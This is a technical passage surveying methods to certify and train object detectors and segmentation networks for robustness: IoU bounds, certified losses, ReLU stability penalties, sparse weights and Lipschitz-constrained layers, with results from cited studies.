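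Cohen and colleagues bound the function as a whole. They use the fact that the IoU rises whenever one side of the predicted box moves towards the matching side of the true box. If the left side sticks out beyond the true box, moving it inwards removes area that was not shared. If it lies inside, moving it outwards changes the IoU in proportion to

A + a − w′h

where w′ is the width of the overlap and h is the height of the predicted box. This is always positive, since w′h can't exceed a. The lowest IoU therefore occurs with every side at one end of its range, which leaves at most 16 boxes to check. Here the worst is the smallest box, from 2 to 18 in both directions, with an IoU of 256 / 400 = 0.64. The proof now succeeds. If the ranges of two opposite sides overlap, the box could shrink to nothing and the bound is 0.

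That bound is exact if the four sides can move independently, but in an anchor-based detector they can't. The smallest box in the example is 16 wide, although the width is known to be at least 18. Brückner and colleagues keep the original limits and express them in terms of the left side z0 and the right side z2:

18 ≤ z0 + z2 ≤ 22 (twice the centre)

18 ≤ z2 − z0 ≤ 22 (the width)

The vertical direction has matching limits. Within these limits, the lowest IoU can occur only at 13 positions in each direction: 4 where a limit on the centre meets a limit on the size, 8 where a limit crosses the line of one of the true box's sides, and 1 where both sides match the true box. Combining the horizontal and vertical positions gives 169 boxes. The method discards those that break a limit and takes the lowest IoU among the rest. In the example, the lowest IoU comes from an 18 × 18 box inside the true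 box, so the bound is 324 / 400 = 0.81.

| Method | What may vary independently | Lower bound on the IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic at each step | overlap and box area | 0.36 |
| Cohen and colleagues | the four sides | 0.64 |
| Brückner and colleagues | centre, width and height | 0.81 |

In verification, the 169-point method gave IoU ranges more than 50% tighter than those of Cohen and colleagues, but overall performance was similar because each bound took longer to compute. The extra time should matter less in training, which needs the IoU only for the few matched anchors.

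Small objects are hardest to protect under any of these methods. If every side of a correctly predicted square box can move by up to 2 pixels, the guaranteed IoU is 0.92 for a box 100 pixels wide, 0.64 for 20 pixels and 0.25 for 8 pixels. A distant pedestrian therefore needs much tighter bounds than a nearby car.

### Whether gradients can pass through

All three bounds consist of sums, products, divisions, minima and maxima, so they have a gradient almost everywhere. When a bound takes the minimum over several boxes, the gradient flows through the worst box, as in max pooling. The bound doesn't jump when a different box becomes the worst, because the two boxes have the same IoU at that point.

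The difficulty is that the gradient can be zero. Let every side of the 20-pixel box move by up to r pixels. For r up to 10, the step-by-step bound and the one by Cohen and colleagues are

(20 − 2r)² / (400 + 160r) and (20 − 2r)² / 400

At r = 2, reducing r slightly raises either bound by about 0.16 per pixel, so both would give a useful training signal. When r is 10 or more, both bounds are 0, and the loss has no gradient to narrow the intervals. The 169-point bound also becomes flat once the limits allow the box to miss the object. An untrained network can easily have intervals this wide.

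Smooth ℓ1 has a gradient no matter how wide the interval is, so it looks like the better box term for the start of training. Training can switch to the IoU term once the lower bounds on IoU are above zero for most matched boxes.

Tighter bounds can also provide less gradient for training. In the example, the worst box under the 169-point method lies inside the true box, so narrowing the limits on the centre slightly doesn't improve the bound, and only the limits on width and height receive a gradient. This is one reason to keep some of the smooth ℓ1 term throughout training.

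The bounds on the network matter even more than the IoU formula. Cohen and colleagues tested small convolutional networks that output the four sides of one box, on a few dozen images per task. One task was runway detection with independent noise of up to ε = 0.0004 in the ℓ∞ norm, which is a tenth of a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of boxes proved to keep an IoU of at least 0.5.

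| Bounds on the network | IoU step by step | IoU bounded directly |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 0% | 8.3% |
| CROWN | 25.0% | 97.2% |

Bounding the IoU directly made a large difference with CROWN but none with IBP, whose intervals were already too wide. A detector trained with IBP would first have to learn weights that keep those intervals narrow, as classifiers trained with IBP do, and these results don't measure how much accuracy it would lose by doing so.

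### A loss for every pixel

For segmentation, the classifier's worst-case loss applies at each pixel p, and the total is the average over all N pixels:

L_seg = (1/N) Σ_p log(1 + Σ_k exp(−m_low(p, k)))

A pixel is certified if its worst-case loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the same threshold used to certify a whole image. The uncertified share of pixels is therefore at most L_seg / 0.69, so an average loss of 0.07 guarantees that at least about 90% of pixels are correct and certified.

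L_seg is as pessimistic as pixel-by-pixel verification, even when every margin bound is exact. Suppose an image has two pixels, with margins 0.5 + x and 0.5 − x, where x is a single alteration between −1 and 1. Either margin can fall to −0.5, so the certified loss is 0.97 for each pixel and therefore on average. But when one margin is −0.5, the other is 1.5, and the true worst-case average is 0.59. Training on L_seg defends against an attacker who could choose a different x for each pixel.

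The amount of pessimism depends on the perturbation set. With independent pixel noise, two labels can both reach their worst case at once if their receptive fields don't overlap, so the pessimism arises only between pixels that share some input. With brightness or blur, a single number controls the whole image, so the pessimism can arise between any two pixels. Dividing that number's range into pieces, as for blur, also reduces the pessimism, because the loss then takes the worst piece for the whole image instead of for each pixel.

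Object edges will keep a high loss almost regardless of the training. The highest score has to change from "pedestrian" to "road" somewhere, and the margin between them is small on both sides of that line. Suppose the margin falls by 1 per pixel towards the edge and the bounds allow it to move by 2. Then a band 2 pixels wide inside the edge can't be certified. That band covers about 5% of a lorry of 200 by 150 pixels, half of a pedestrian of 10 by 25 pixels, and all of a pole 4 pixels wide.

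Rare classes also contribute very little to the average. The same pedestrian covers 250 of the 2.1 million pixels in a 1,024-by-2,048 street scene. Even with a certified loss of 5 at each of those pixels, the pedestrian would add only 0.0006 to L_seg. Predicting road for the whole area would barely raise the loss and would remove an edge that is hard to certify.

Averaging within each class before averaging across classes corrects the first problem. If the pedestrian is the only one in the image and there are 19 classes, its contribution rises to 0.26. But thin objects consist mostly of edge, so this averaging also gives more weight to pixels that the network may never be able to certify. A sensible compromise is to leave a narrow band around each edge out of the certified term but keep it in the ordinary loss, so that the network still learns where the edges are. The later verification should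 include the band, since a car has to locate the kerb.

### Memory and time at full resolution

Interval bounds barely fit in memory at full resolution. A layer with 64 channels at 1,024 by 2,048 has 134 million values, or 0.54 GB at four bytes each. Training with IBP stores a lower bound, an upper bound and the ordinary value until the backward pass, so the layer needs 1.6 GB per image. Ten such layers need 16 GB. Half resolution reduces this to 4 GB, and 256-by-256 crops reduce it to 0.5 GB. Crops are harmless if the receptive field is small, but otherwise many of their pixels lack the context they would have in the full image.

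Merging the last layer with the subtraction of scores tightened the margins slightly for classifiers, but it takes more memory for segmentation because the true class in a street scene varies from pixel to pixel. With 19 classes there are 171 pairs, and computing a radius for every pair at every pixel takes another 1.4 GB. Bounding the scores separately avoids the extra memory but gives looser margins.

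Linear relaxation is far more demanding than interval bounds. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation on a YOLO network with 640-by-640 images may need more than 5,000 GB of memory. That figure presumably refers to methods that store a formula for each neuron in terms of the network's inputs, because intervals need only two numbers per neuron. For segmentation, running a backward pass for each margin would produce 18 formulas at each of 2.1 million pixels, or 38 million in all.

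A technique called loss fusion might avoid most of this. It treats the loss as the network's last layer and bounds that one number, instead of bounding every margin and then computing the loss. *CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark for certified training, puts the saving at a factor equal to the number of classes. The saving could be much larger in segmentation, because the average loss over all pixels is also a single number.

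Fusion could also reduce the pessimism. In the two-pixel example, each pixel's loss curves upwards as a function of its margin, so it lies below the straight line joining its end points, 0.97 at a margin of −0.5 and 0.20 at 1.5. The two margins always add up to 1, so the average of the two lines is 0.59 for every x, which is the true worst case. The bound would not be exact in a real network, because the hidden layers add slack. Tighter relaxations have also often trained worse than intervals, but the idea is still worth testing on a small segmentation network.

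### What researchers have trained so far

Almost nobody has used these losses in practice. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues called certified training for object detection an open question. They suggested it as a possible remedy after finding that a brightness shift of 0.002 reduced the guaranteed IoU to 0.34 on one image taken far from the runway. They also argued that their IoU bound requires little enough computation to use at every training step, but left the experiment for future work.

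The closest published attempt appears to be *Towards certified object detectors*, a 2025 conference paper by Nirala and Sarkar on detecting runways with YOLO. Brückner and colleagues describe its method as IBP without branching. They call its networks toy models and say the approach does not scale to realistic detectors. They do not mention a certified training loss, a clean accuracy or a certified accuracy, so it is unclear from their description whether Nirala and Sarkar answered the open question.

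A search found no detector trained on a certified loss in preprints posted since June 2025, and no segmentation network trained with IBP in those posted since June 2024. *LipSSD*, from July 2026, still describes certified defences for detection as early-stage. The certified segmentation networks of Massena and colleagues work on Cityscapes, but they limit the Lipschitz constant instead of being trained on interval bounds.

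An engineer who wants to try a certified detection loss should therefore treat it as an experiment and start with the setup most likely to succeed, such as a small YOLO with average pooling, trained on images with one object each against brightness changes split into a few pieces. Independent pixel noise is a much harder target. The ImageNet classifier that Gowal and colleagues trained with IBP against such noise lost most of its clean accuracy, and a detector has to place a box as well as classify the object.

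## Adding a penalty that keeps neurons stable

A lighter alternative to a certified loss is to keep the ordinary or adversarial loss and add a term that makes the network easier to verify. This term usually penalizes the number of unstable ReLUs, because each neuron that becomes stable halves the worst-case number of cases an exact verifier must check (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025).

### A loss for unstable neurons

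Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, introduced the ReLU stability loss. If bound propagation places a neuron's input between l and u, the neuron adds

−tanh(1 + lu)

to the training loss, multiplied by a small weight. The product lu is negative for an unstable neuron and positive for a stable one, so lowering the loss pushes l and u towards the same sign. A plain count of unstable neurons would have a slope of zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow.

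Writing the range as a centre c and a radius r shows how training can lower the penalty:

lu = (c − r)(c + r) = c² − r²

The penalty can move the centre away from zero in either direction or shrink the radius. If the centre is exactly zero, only the radius receives a gradient.

The tanh keeps a few neurons from dominating the penalty, but it also flattens the slope for wide ranges. For a neuron with a range of −3 to 3, the gradient with respect to the radius is about a millionth of that for a neuron with a range of −1 to 1. The penalty therefore has almost no effect on a deep network whose interval bounds have become very wide. It can also fall without stabilising any neurons. Dividing a neuron's weights and bias by 10 turns a range of −2 to 2 into −0.2 to 0.2 and lowers its penalty from 1.00 to −0.74, but the next layer can multiply by 10 and restore the original function, so it's worth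 logging the number of unstable neurons alongside the penalty.

*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) instead penalizes the distance to stability, which is min(|l|, u) for an unstable neuron. The slope of this penalty stays the same however wide the range from l to u is, but shrinking the weights lowers this penalty too.

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) proves that deciding exactly whether a ReLU is stable is NP-hard, so both penalties depend on computed limits. Interval limits never miss an unstable neuron, but they also flag stable ones, which the penalty then restricts unnecessarily. In the last hidden layer of one MNIST network, Xiao and colleagues counted 70 unstable neurons per image with plain intervals and 32 with an exact verifier.

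### Why interval bounds gain so little

Adding 0.3 inside each ReLU of the earlier two-neuron example gives

y = 1 − ReLU(x1 − x2 + 0.3) − ReLU(x2 − x1 + 0.3)

Both inputs still start at 0.5 and move by up to 0.1, so the input to each ReLU now lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Both neurons are stable and pass their inputs on unchanged. Linear propagation cancels x1 and x2 and gives y = 0.4 exactly, without relaxing the ReLUs or splitting into cases.

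Plain intervals give [0, 0.8], twice as wide as the [0.6, 1.0] they gave before the change, because the ReLUs are now stable and no longer cut off the negative half of each range. The property y ≥ 0.7 is now false, but raising the constant from 1 to 1.6 would bring y back to 1. Linear propagation would then prove the property, but intervals would still fail, with the same lower bound of 0.6 as before the change.

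Subtracting 0.3 instead of adding it would make both neurons inactive, so each would output zero and interval bounds would also give y = 1 exactly. Interval bounds are therefore tighter when neurons stay off than when they stay on, which is one reason the regularisation in IBP training balances inactive and active neurons. A network whose neurons all stay on is linear over the perturbation set, and interval bounds can be very loose on linear networks, as Mao and colleagues showed with their formula.

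A stability penalty therefore suits complete verifiers and linear relaxation, but it can't replace IBP training for a segmentation network that only intervals can handle at full resolution. Xiao and colleagues reduce the mismatch with an improved interval method that merges always-active neurons into the next layer before taking absolute values. This method would give y = 0.4 in the example, but it needs too much memory for their larger networks.

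Stability also makes the network in the example less sensitive. The original network responded to any difference between x1 and x2, while the new one gives the same output for all differences up to 0.3. Stability around each image is harmless in itself, since a neuron can stay on around one photograph and off around another. But a strong penalty encourages neurons to stay on, or off, for every photograph, and a network of such neurons is nearly linear and can't learn much.

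### Sparse weights

Xiao and colleagues combined the stability loss with simpler measures. They used L1 regularisation, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, to drive many weights towards zero. They then set every weight smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero. They also replaced ReLUs that rarely switched, using a constant zero for those active on fewer than 10% of training images and a linear unit for those inactive on fewer than 10%.

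They tested the combination on a small MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each image, the verifier solves a mixed-integer program, which is a set of linear constraints with an on-off variable for each unstable ReLU. Each row of the table adds one measure to the row above.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs per image | Time to build the program | Time to solve it |
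|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 651 s | 2,970 s |
| + L1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 79 s | 22.0 s |
| + removing small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 19.3 s | 11.7 s |
| + replacing ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 9.6 s | 6.4 s |
| + stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 5.0 s | 0.5 s |

The first row covers 100 images with an hour for each, and the others cover 10,000 images with two minutes for each.

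Most of the improvement came from L1 regularisation, which removed two-thirds of the unstable neurons. This fits the interval formula, in which smaller weights narrow the ranges. Removing the small weights halved the solving time and cut the building time by three-quarters, but left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged, so its benefit must come mainly from giving the solver a smaller program.

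That distinction explains a seemingly contradictory result. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, found that removing between 10% and 90% of the smallest weights made an MNIST network no easier to verify. Their verifiers rely on linear bounds, which tiny weights barely affect.

Their own method makes a trained network sparse without retraining it. It solves a linear program for one layer at a time, minimising the sum of the absolute values of the weights under conditions that must hold on a set of validation images. Every neuron in that layer and the later ones must stay on or off as before, the layer's outputs must stay within a set tolerance of their old values, and the predicted class must not change. Fixing the on-off states makes the problem linear.

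On MNIST networks with 2 to 8 fully connected layers, the method allowed a linear-relaxation verifier to prove far more images robust. The share rose from 33.5% to 85% with two layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.02, and from 0.5% to 22% with eight layers of 200. The headline figure of up to 76 times more verified samples matches a case in which the share rose from 0.5% to 38%. The test set had 200 images, so this was a real gain, from 1 image to 76, but the ratio is so large because the starting count was a single image.

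Some of the improvement is in robustness itself. Baninajjar and colleagues ran an exact verifier on the original and sparse versions of the smallest network, with a separate case for each of the 9 wrong classes for each of 200 images. In 269 of the 1,800 cases, the verifier proved that the original network was not robust and that the sparse one was. They found no case of the reverse, and timeouts fell from 954 to 288.

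Average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5% on small networks that detect epileptic seizures and rose from 91.5% to 92.0% on networks that detect irregular heartbeats. The linear programs took 40 to 618 seconds per MNIST network. They would grow quickly for a detector, because every validation image adds a constraint for every neuron from the current layer to the output.

### What the stability loss adds

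In the last row of the MNIST table, solving time falls by a factor of 13 and clean accuracy drops by a quarter of a point. Total time, which includes building the program, falls only from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, a factor of 2.9. The worst-case number of cases falls by a factor of 2¹⁷⁷, so it is a poor guide to actual running time.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced accuracy much more. At ε = 8/255, it nearly tripled certified accuracy, from 7.09% to 20.27%, but clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under attack from 31.28% to 26.78%. The true robust accuracy was between 7.1% and 31.3% without the penalty and between 20.3% and 22.7% with it. The network trained with the penalty is therefore much easier to verify, but it may well be less robust.

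Certified training soon improved on these results. Gowal and colleagues' IBP networks had higher certified accuracy in both settings. The penalty is still of interest because engineers can add it to almost any training procedure.

In *Training for Verification* (2024), Xu, Mozumder and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends to newer verifiers. They compared the stability loss with two other techniques. Bias shaping shifts a neuron's bias just far enough to stabilise it, so a range of −0.2 to 2.2 would become 0 to 2.4. Stable pruning deletes unstable neurons whose upper limit is close to zero, then trains the network further to repair the damage. The researchers combined each technique with six ways of estimating l and u, and verified the networks with α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum, three of the strongest tools in the 2022 verification competition.

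The best combinations solved up to 5.92 times as many problems as ordinary training and ran up to 14 times as fast, without losing test accuracy. Giving up about one point of accuracy raised the best speed-up to more than 30 times. A problem also counts as solved when the verifier finds a counterexample, so these figures measure how easy the network is to verify, not how robust it is.

The gains depended heavily on the architecture. On a network with six fully connected layers, the stability loss raised the share of stable neurons by 55 percentage points. On the one convolutional network, most neurons were already stable, and the best technique added only about one point, with modest speed-ups. The perturbations on that network were also tiny, at most 0.0026, which is two-thirds of a grey level if pixels run from 0 to 1. The convolutional result is the least encouraging one for detectors,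 which consist mainly of convolutions.

Tighter estimates of l and u didn't generally help. Plain intervals, intervals that track formulas, and even the ranges seen in the current training batch gave the best results. The most precise estimator made training with the stability loss take more than five times as long, and Xu and colleagues judged that combination too slow for practical use.

### Comparing nearby images instead of bounds

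Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, avoid computing l and u altogether. They call a neuron consistent if its input has the same sign on an image x and an altered version x′. Their loss is

L = cross-entropy(x) − β · min C(x, x′), over x′ in the perturbation set

where C measures consistency across the network and β sets the weight of the penalty. As in adversarial training, repeated gradient steps search for the altered image, but here the search looks for the image that makes the neurons behave most differently.

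Because signs have no useful gradient, C uses the cosine similarity between the inputs to a layer's ReLUs on the two images. It also includes a term that keeps the network's outputs similar. A neuron can change sign with little effect on the cosine similarity. If two neurons have inputs of 10 and 0.1 on one image and 10 and −0.1 on the other, the similarity is 0.9998 even though the second neuron has switched. The search can also miss the worst image, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that any neuron is stable. However, exploding bounds can't flatten the gradient of C.

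The most useful comparison holds clean accuracy roughly constant. It uses a CIFAR-10 classifier with 2.5 million parameters and ε = 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and runs α,β-CROWN on 200 images with a limit of three minutes per image. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that rewards similar outputs on clean and altered images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Stable neurons | Images proved robust |
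|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 77.8% | 60.1% | 17.0% | 2 |
| TRADES | 77.6% | 64.0% | 27.7% | 11 |
| Stability loss | 78.0% | 61.2% | 21.9% | 5 |
| Consistency | 77.0% | 66.7% | 80.1% | 51 |

All four networks resist attacks on at least 60% of images, so the large differences in the last column come mostly from how easy the networks are to verify. At a clean accuracy of 83.3%, the consistency penalty gave only 2 proofs. On a much smaller network with about 69% clean accuracy, the penalty gave 92 proofs and the stability loss gave 89, which is no real difference.

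Combining the two penalties can make many more images verifiable than using either alone. On an MNIST network trained at ε = 0.3 and verified at ε = 0.2, verification succeeded for 1.5% of images with the stability loss alone, 46.3% with the consistency loss alone, and 88.5% with both. Clean accuracy was 98.8% with both, compared with 99.3% for the stability loss alone.

A high share of stable neurons isn't enough to make a large network verifiable. At ε = 0.3, consistency training kept 52.5% of the same network's neurons stable, but the verifier proved nothing. The network has about 48,000 ReLUs, so about 23,000 remained unstable.

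Liu and colleagues also report better results than SABR, the certified training method that applies IBP to a small box, but the comparison is weak. Their SABR network was provably robust on only 22% of 50 MNIST images at ε = 0.1, far below what plain IBP training achieved in Gowal and colleagues' experiments, so poor tuning or an unsuitable network is a likely cause. On CIFAR-10, the two methods differed by only two images, 27 against 25.

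### Finding stable neurons without retraining

A verifier can also exploit stability in the original network without reducing its accuracy. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriStable, a tool based on this idea. Whenever branch and bound fixes one neuron as on or off, other neurons may be stable over the smaller set of inputs that remains. In the original two-neuron example, neither neuron is stable over the full perturbation set, but assuming x1 > x2 switches the second one off. VeriStable looks for such neurons by tightening the limits of those closest to zero, and it never has to split the ones it finds.

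They tested the tool on 51 difficult MNIST problems, with 15 minutes for each:

| Verifier | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| NeuralSAT, the tool that VeriStable extends | 4 |
| + finding stable neurons | 6 |
| + parallel search | 14 |
| + finding stable neurons and parallel search | 38 |
| + both, and restarting stalled searches | 48 |
| α,β-CROWN | 40 |

Finding stable neurons helped little alone, but with parallel search it raised the number of solved problems from 14 to 38. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less fair because Duong and colleagues removed every problem that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB could solve within 200 seconds. Across all six of their benchmarks, VeriStable proved 440 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 432.

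This approach weakens the case for retraining, since a better verifier may achieve some of the same speed-up without changing the network. But it can't stabilise a neuron that actually switches within the perturbation set. If thousands do, the search may still take too long, and retraining can reduce the number that switch. The two approaches are compatible, and three of the four researchers who developed VeriStable also worked on *Training for Verification*. It makes sense to try the strongest available verifier on the existing network first, and to add a penalty only if too many cases time out.

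### Setting the weight for a detector or segmentation network

None of these studies tests a detector or a segmentation network. Nearly all the evidence comes from classifiers for images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels, and Xu and colleagues leave large real-world networks for future work. The 2026 verification competition includes a benchmark for training methods that ease verification, but it consists of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons, according to Ladner and colleagues. The closest evidence for detection comes from the competition's simplified YOLOv2, but its weight penalty was only one of several changes that eased verification, so the penalty's own effect is unknown.

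A stability penalty seems most worth trying on a small detector with independent pixel noise. It can help less with brightness changes, because the search on Brückner and colleagues' SSD already needed few cases per image.

A small receptive field would make segmentation networks easier to verify. In the three-layer network described earlier, each pixel's scores depend on 544 ReLUs. If 80% were stable, about 109 would be unstable, close to the number in the MNIST network that took 5.5 seconds per image. At that speed, checking every pixel of a 1,024-by-1,024 image would take 66 days, so complete verification would have to focus on selected pixels, such as those in the vehicle's path.

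The penalty's weight has to be tuned separately for each network and ε. Xiao and colleagues used 0.00012 for MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 0.002 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. These values don't transfer to a detector, because the penalty is summed over all neurons. Their MNIST network has about 4,800 ReLUs, so a network with 4.8 million would need a weight a thousand times smaller for the same total effect. Averaging over neurons removes this dependence on network size, and the equivalent MNIST weight is then about 0.6.

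Liu and colleagues varied β on a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 and tried to verify 50 images. The times exclude images for which the verifier found a counterexample.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Stable neurons | Images proved robust | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0 | 180 s |
| 1 | 72.2% | 49.1% | 42.1% | 11 | 96 s |
| 3 | 70.0% | 53.2% | 60.9% | 17 | 71 s |
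| 6 | 67.1% | 52.5% | 71.8% | 16 | 43 s |
| 9 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 74.3% | 16 | 34 s |

The best value here is about 3. Higher values make verification faster but don't increase the number of proofs, and they reduce clean accuracy by up to 4 points.

An engineer can run the same kind of search on a detector with a moderate amount of compute, because the penalty doesn't have to be present throughout training. Xiao and colleagues added it only for the last 20% of training on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST they found no significant difference between adding it late and using it throughout. It makes sense to set the L1 weight first, at the highest value that doesn't reduce clean accuracy, and then fine-tune several copies of the network, each with a stability weight about three times the previous one. For each copy, the engineer should run the intended verifier on a few hundred held-out images and record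 the proofs, counterexamples and timeouts, along with precision or IoU for each class. The stability weight is high enough once the number of proofs stops rising. If counterexamples increase as timeouts fall, the penalty is making the network easier to verify but less robust.

The penalty's weight can also differ between layers. In the MNIST network without the stability loss, about 2% of the neurons in the first layer were unstable, 12% in the second and 32% in the third. The large early layers of a detector may therefore need only a light penalty. Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10: penalising all layers equally gave 68.1% clean accuracy and 18 proofs out of 50, while penalising the large layers least gave 71.2% and 16 proofs.

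## Limiting the network's sensitivity by construction

A stability penalty shortens a verifier's search, but a high-resolution segmentation network has too many pixels for a search to be feasible. An engineer can avoid the search by limiting how much the network's scores can change when the image changes. If every layer has such a limit, one ordinary pass through the network gives a guarantee for every pixel.

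### Layers that can't amplify a change

A network f has a Lipschitz constant of L in the ℓ2 norm if, for every image x and every alteration δ,

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

For a linear layer, the smallest valid L is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. ReLU has a constant of 1. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a network whose layers all have constants of at most 1 also has a constant of at most 1.

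In an ordinary network, the product is a valid bound but too large to be useful. Twenty layers that can each double a change give a constant of about a million. The product also overstates the true constant, because it assumes that each layer stretches most in exactly the direction the previous layer did. In the earlier two-neuron example, the layers have constants of 2 and 1.41, which multiply to 2.83, but the true constant is 1.41. Moving both inputs by 0.1 is a change of 0.141 in the ℓ2 norm, so the product gives a lower bound on y of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, the same loose value that intervals gave.

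Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value caps the constant at 1, but it can leave the other singular values far below 1. A useful signal that ten layers each halve arrives at a thousandth of its size, and the differences between scores shrink with it. Orthogonal layers avoid this by keeping all the singular values at 1. (A layer with fewer outputs than inputs still has to discard some directions.) *LipSSD* gets close to orthogonality by repeating the step

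M ← 1.5 M − 0.5 M MᵀM

which turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal because neighbouring windows share pixels. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) proves that orthogonalising the kernel as a plain matrix is enough if the stride equals the kernel width, because the windows don't overlap. Merging such a kernel with an orthogonal stride-1 kernel gives an orthogonal convolution of any size and stride. The method also supports dilated and transposed convolutions, which segmentation networks need.

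The other layers need changes too:

- **Activations.** GroupSort sorts small groups of values instead of setting negative ones to zero, so it preserves their overall length. The function |x| shows the benefit. Two layers of norm 1 with a ReLU between them can produce only |x|/2, but with GroupSort they produce |x| exactly.
- **Skip connections.** If f has a constant of 1, x + f(x) can have a constant of 2, and ten such blocks can reach 1,024. Massena and colleagues divide a sum of N branches by N, and a concatenation of N branches by √N.
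- **Normalisation.** Batch normalisation can multiply a change by 10 or more, as the earlier example with a variance of 0.01 did. Batch centring subtracts only the mean, which moves the original and the altered image equally. To keep signals at a useful size without the division, Massena and colleagues multiply layer outputs by a fixed factor, and L has to include any such factor.
- **Pooling.** Averaging 2-by-2 windows at least halves the length of every signal. The square root of the sum of squares in each window preserves it.

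Some of these choices conflict with the earlier advice for bound-based verifiers. Average pooling needs no relaxation, but root-of-squares pooling does because it is curved. An engineer therefore has to decide early which kind of proof the network is for. Attention suits neither kind. In their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain that attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies inputs together, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

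### From score margins to a guarantee

Suppose a pixel's highest score is s_y and its second highest is s_k, with a margin of m = s_y − s_k. An alteration of size ε changes the pixel's scores by a vector d no longer than Lε. The margin falls by d_k − d_y, which is at most √2 times the length of d. The label therefore can't change under any alteration smaller than

r = m / (√2 · L)

If road scores 2.0, pavement scores 1.8 and L is 1, the radius r is 0.14.

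L also limits the combined change in all the scores across the image, so flips at different pixels share one ℓ2 budget. The same was true earlier for labels with separate receptive fields, but here the fields may overlap. An alteration of size ε can flip a set of pixels only if their squared radii add up to no more than ε². To find the worst case, Massena and colleagues sort the pixels from least to most robust and add up their squared radii until the sum exceeds ε². Pixels that are already wrong have a radius of zero.

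Take four correctly labelled pixels with radii of 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.12, and a budget of 0.1:

| Radius | Squared radius | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 0.12 | 0.0144 | 0.0194 |

The squared budget is 0.01, so at most three pixels can flip and the certified pixel accuracy is 25%. Checking each pixel separately gives the same answer here.

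The joint calculation can give a much stronger guarantee on a real image. If every pixel of a 1,024-by-1,024 image had a radius of 0.001, checking the pixels separately at a budget of 0.1 would certify none of them. The joint calculation would show that at most 0.01 / 0.000001 = 10,000 pixels can flip, which is under 1% of the image, but it wouldn't show which ones.

The running total also shows how large an alteration must be to flip a given number of pixels. In the example, flipping all four requires an alteration of at least √0.0194 = 0.14. Neither calculation needs the true labels if the engineer counts all predictions that could change, not only the correct ones, so a vehicle could run either one on every frame.

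### Choosing between accuracy and robustness

A known constant isn't enough for a useful certificate, because the margins may be tiny. The main setting that controls them is a temperature τ in the training loss:

loss = (1/τ) · cross-entropy(τ · scores)

With two classes, this loss pulls on a pixel's margin m with strength 1 / (1 + exp(τm)). At τ = 1, the strength is 0.52 for a misclassified pixel with a margin of −0.1 and still 0.38 for a correctly classified one with a margin of 0.5, so training keeps widening margins that are already positive. At τ = 20, the strengths are 0.88 and 0.00005, so training concentrates on correcting mistakes. A higher τ therefore favours accuracy over robustness. Brau and colleagues instead define temperature as a number that divides the scores, so an engineer copying a value should check which convention applies. They also describe subtracting √2 · Lε from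 the true class's score during training, which keeps the loss high until the margin is wide enough to certify ε.

The orthogonalisation step adds to training time, but it runs once per weight update, however many images are in the batch. Massena and colleagues found that training on 128-by-128 photographs of cats and dogs took 2.36 times as long as for an ordinary network with batches of 30, and 1.09 times as long with batches of 100. Boissin and colleagues report a 10% slowdown on ImageNet, while LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary SSD. The vehicle doesn't need to do this extra computation, because the finished weights can be stored as ordinary convolutions.

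The need for more training data may be a larger drawback. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment in which doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. Orthogonal backbones also can't start from standard pretrained weights.

### Certified segmentation of street scenes

Massena and colleagues applied these methods to DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network that combines dilated convolutions of different spacings. They trained it on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and report on two easily confused versions.

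One version, tuned for accuracy with a high temperature, reached a pixel accuracy of 92.07% and an mIoU of 51.80%, compared with 94.41% and 64.55% for the same architecture without constraints. The much larger fall in mIoU suggests that the constraint mainly hurts classes that cover few pixels. This version's margins are too small to certify anything useful.

The other version, trained at τ = 20, certifies 81.80% of pixels at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Its clean pixel accuracy must be at least that high, but Massena and colleagues don't report it. The 92.07% and 81.80% figures come from different networks, so the 10-point gap between them doesn't measure the accuracy lost to certification.

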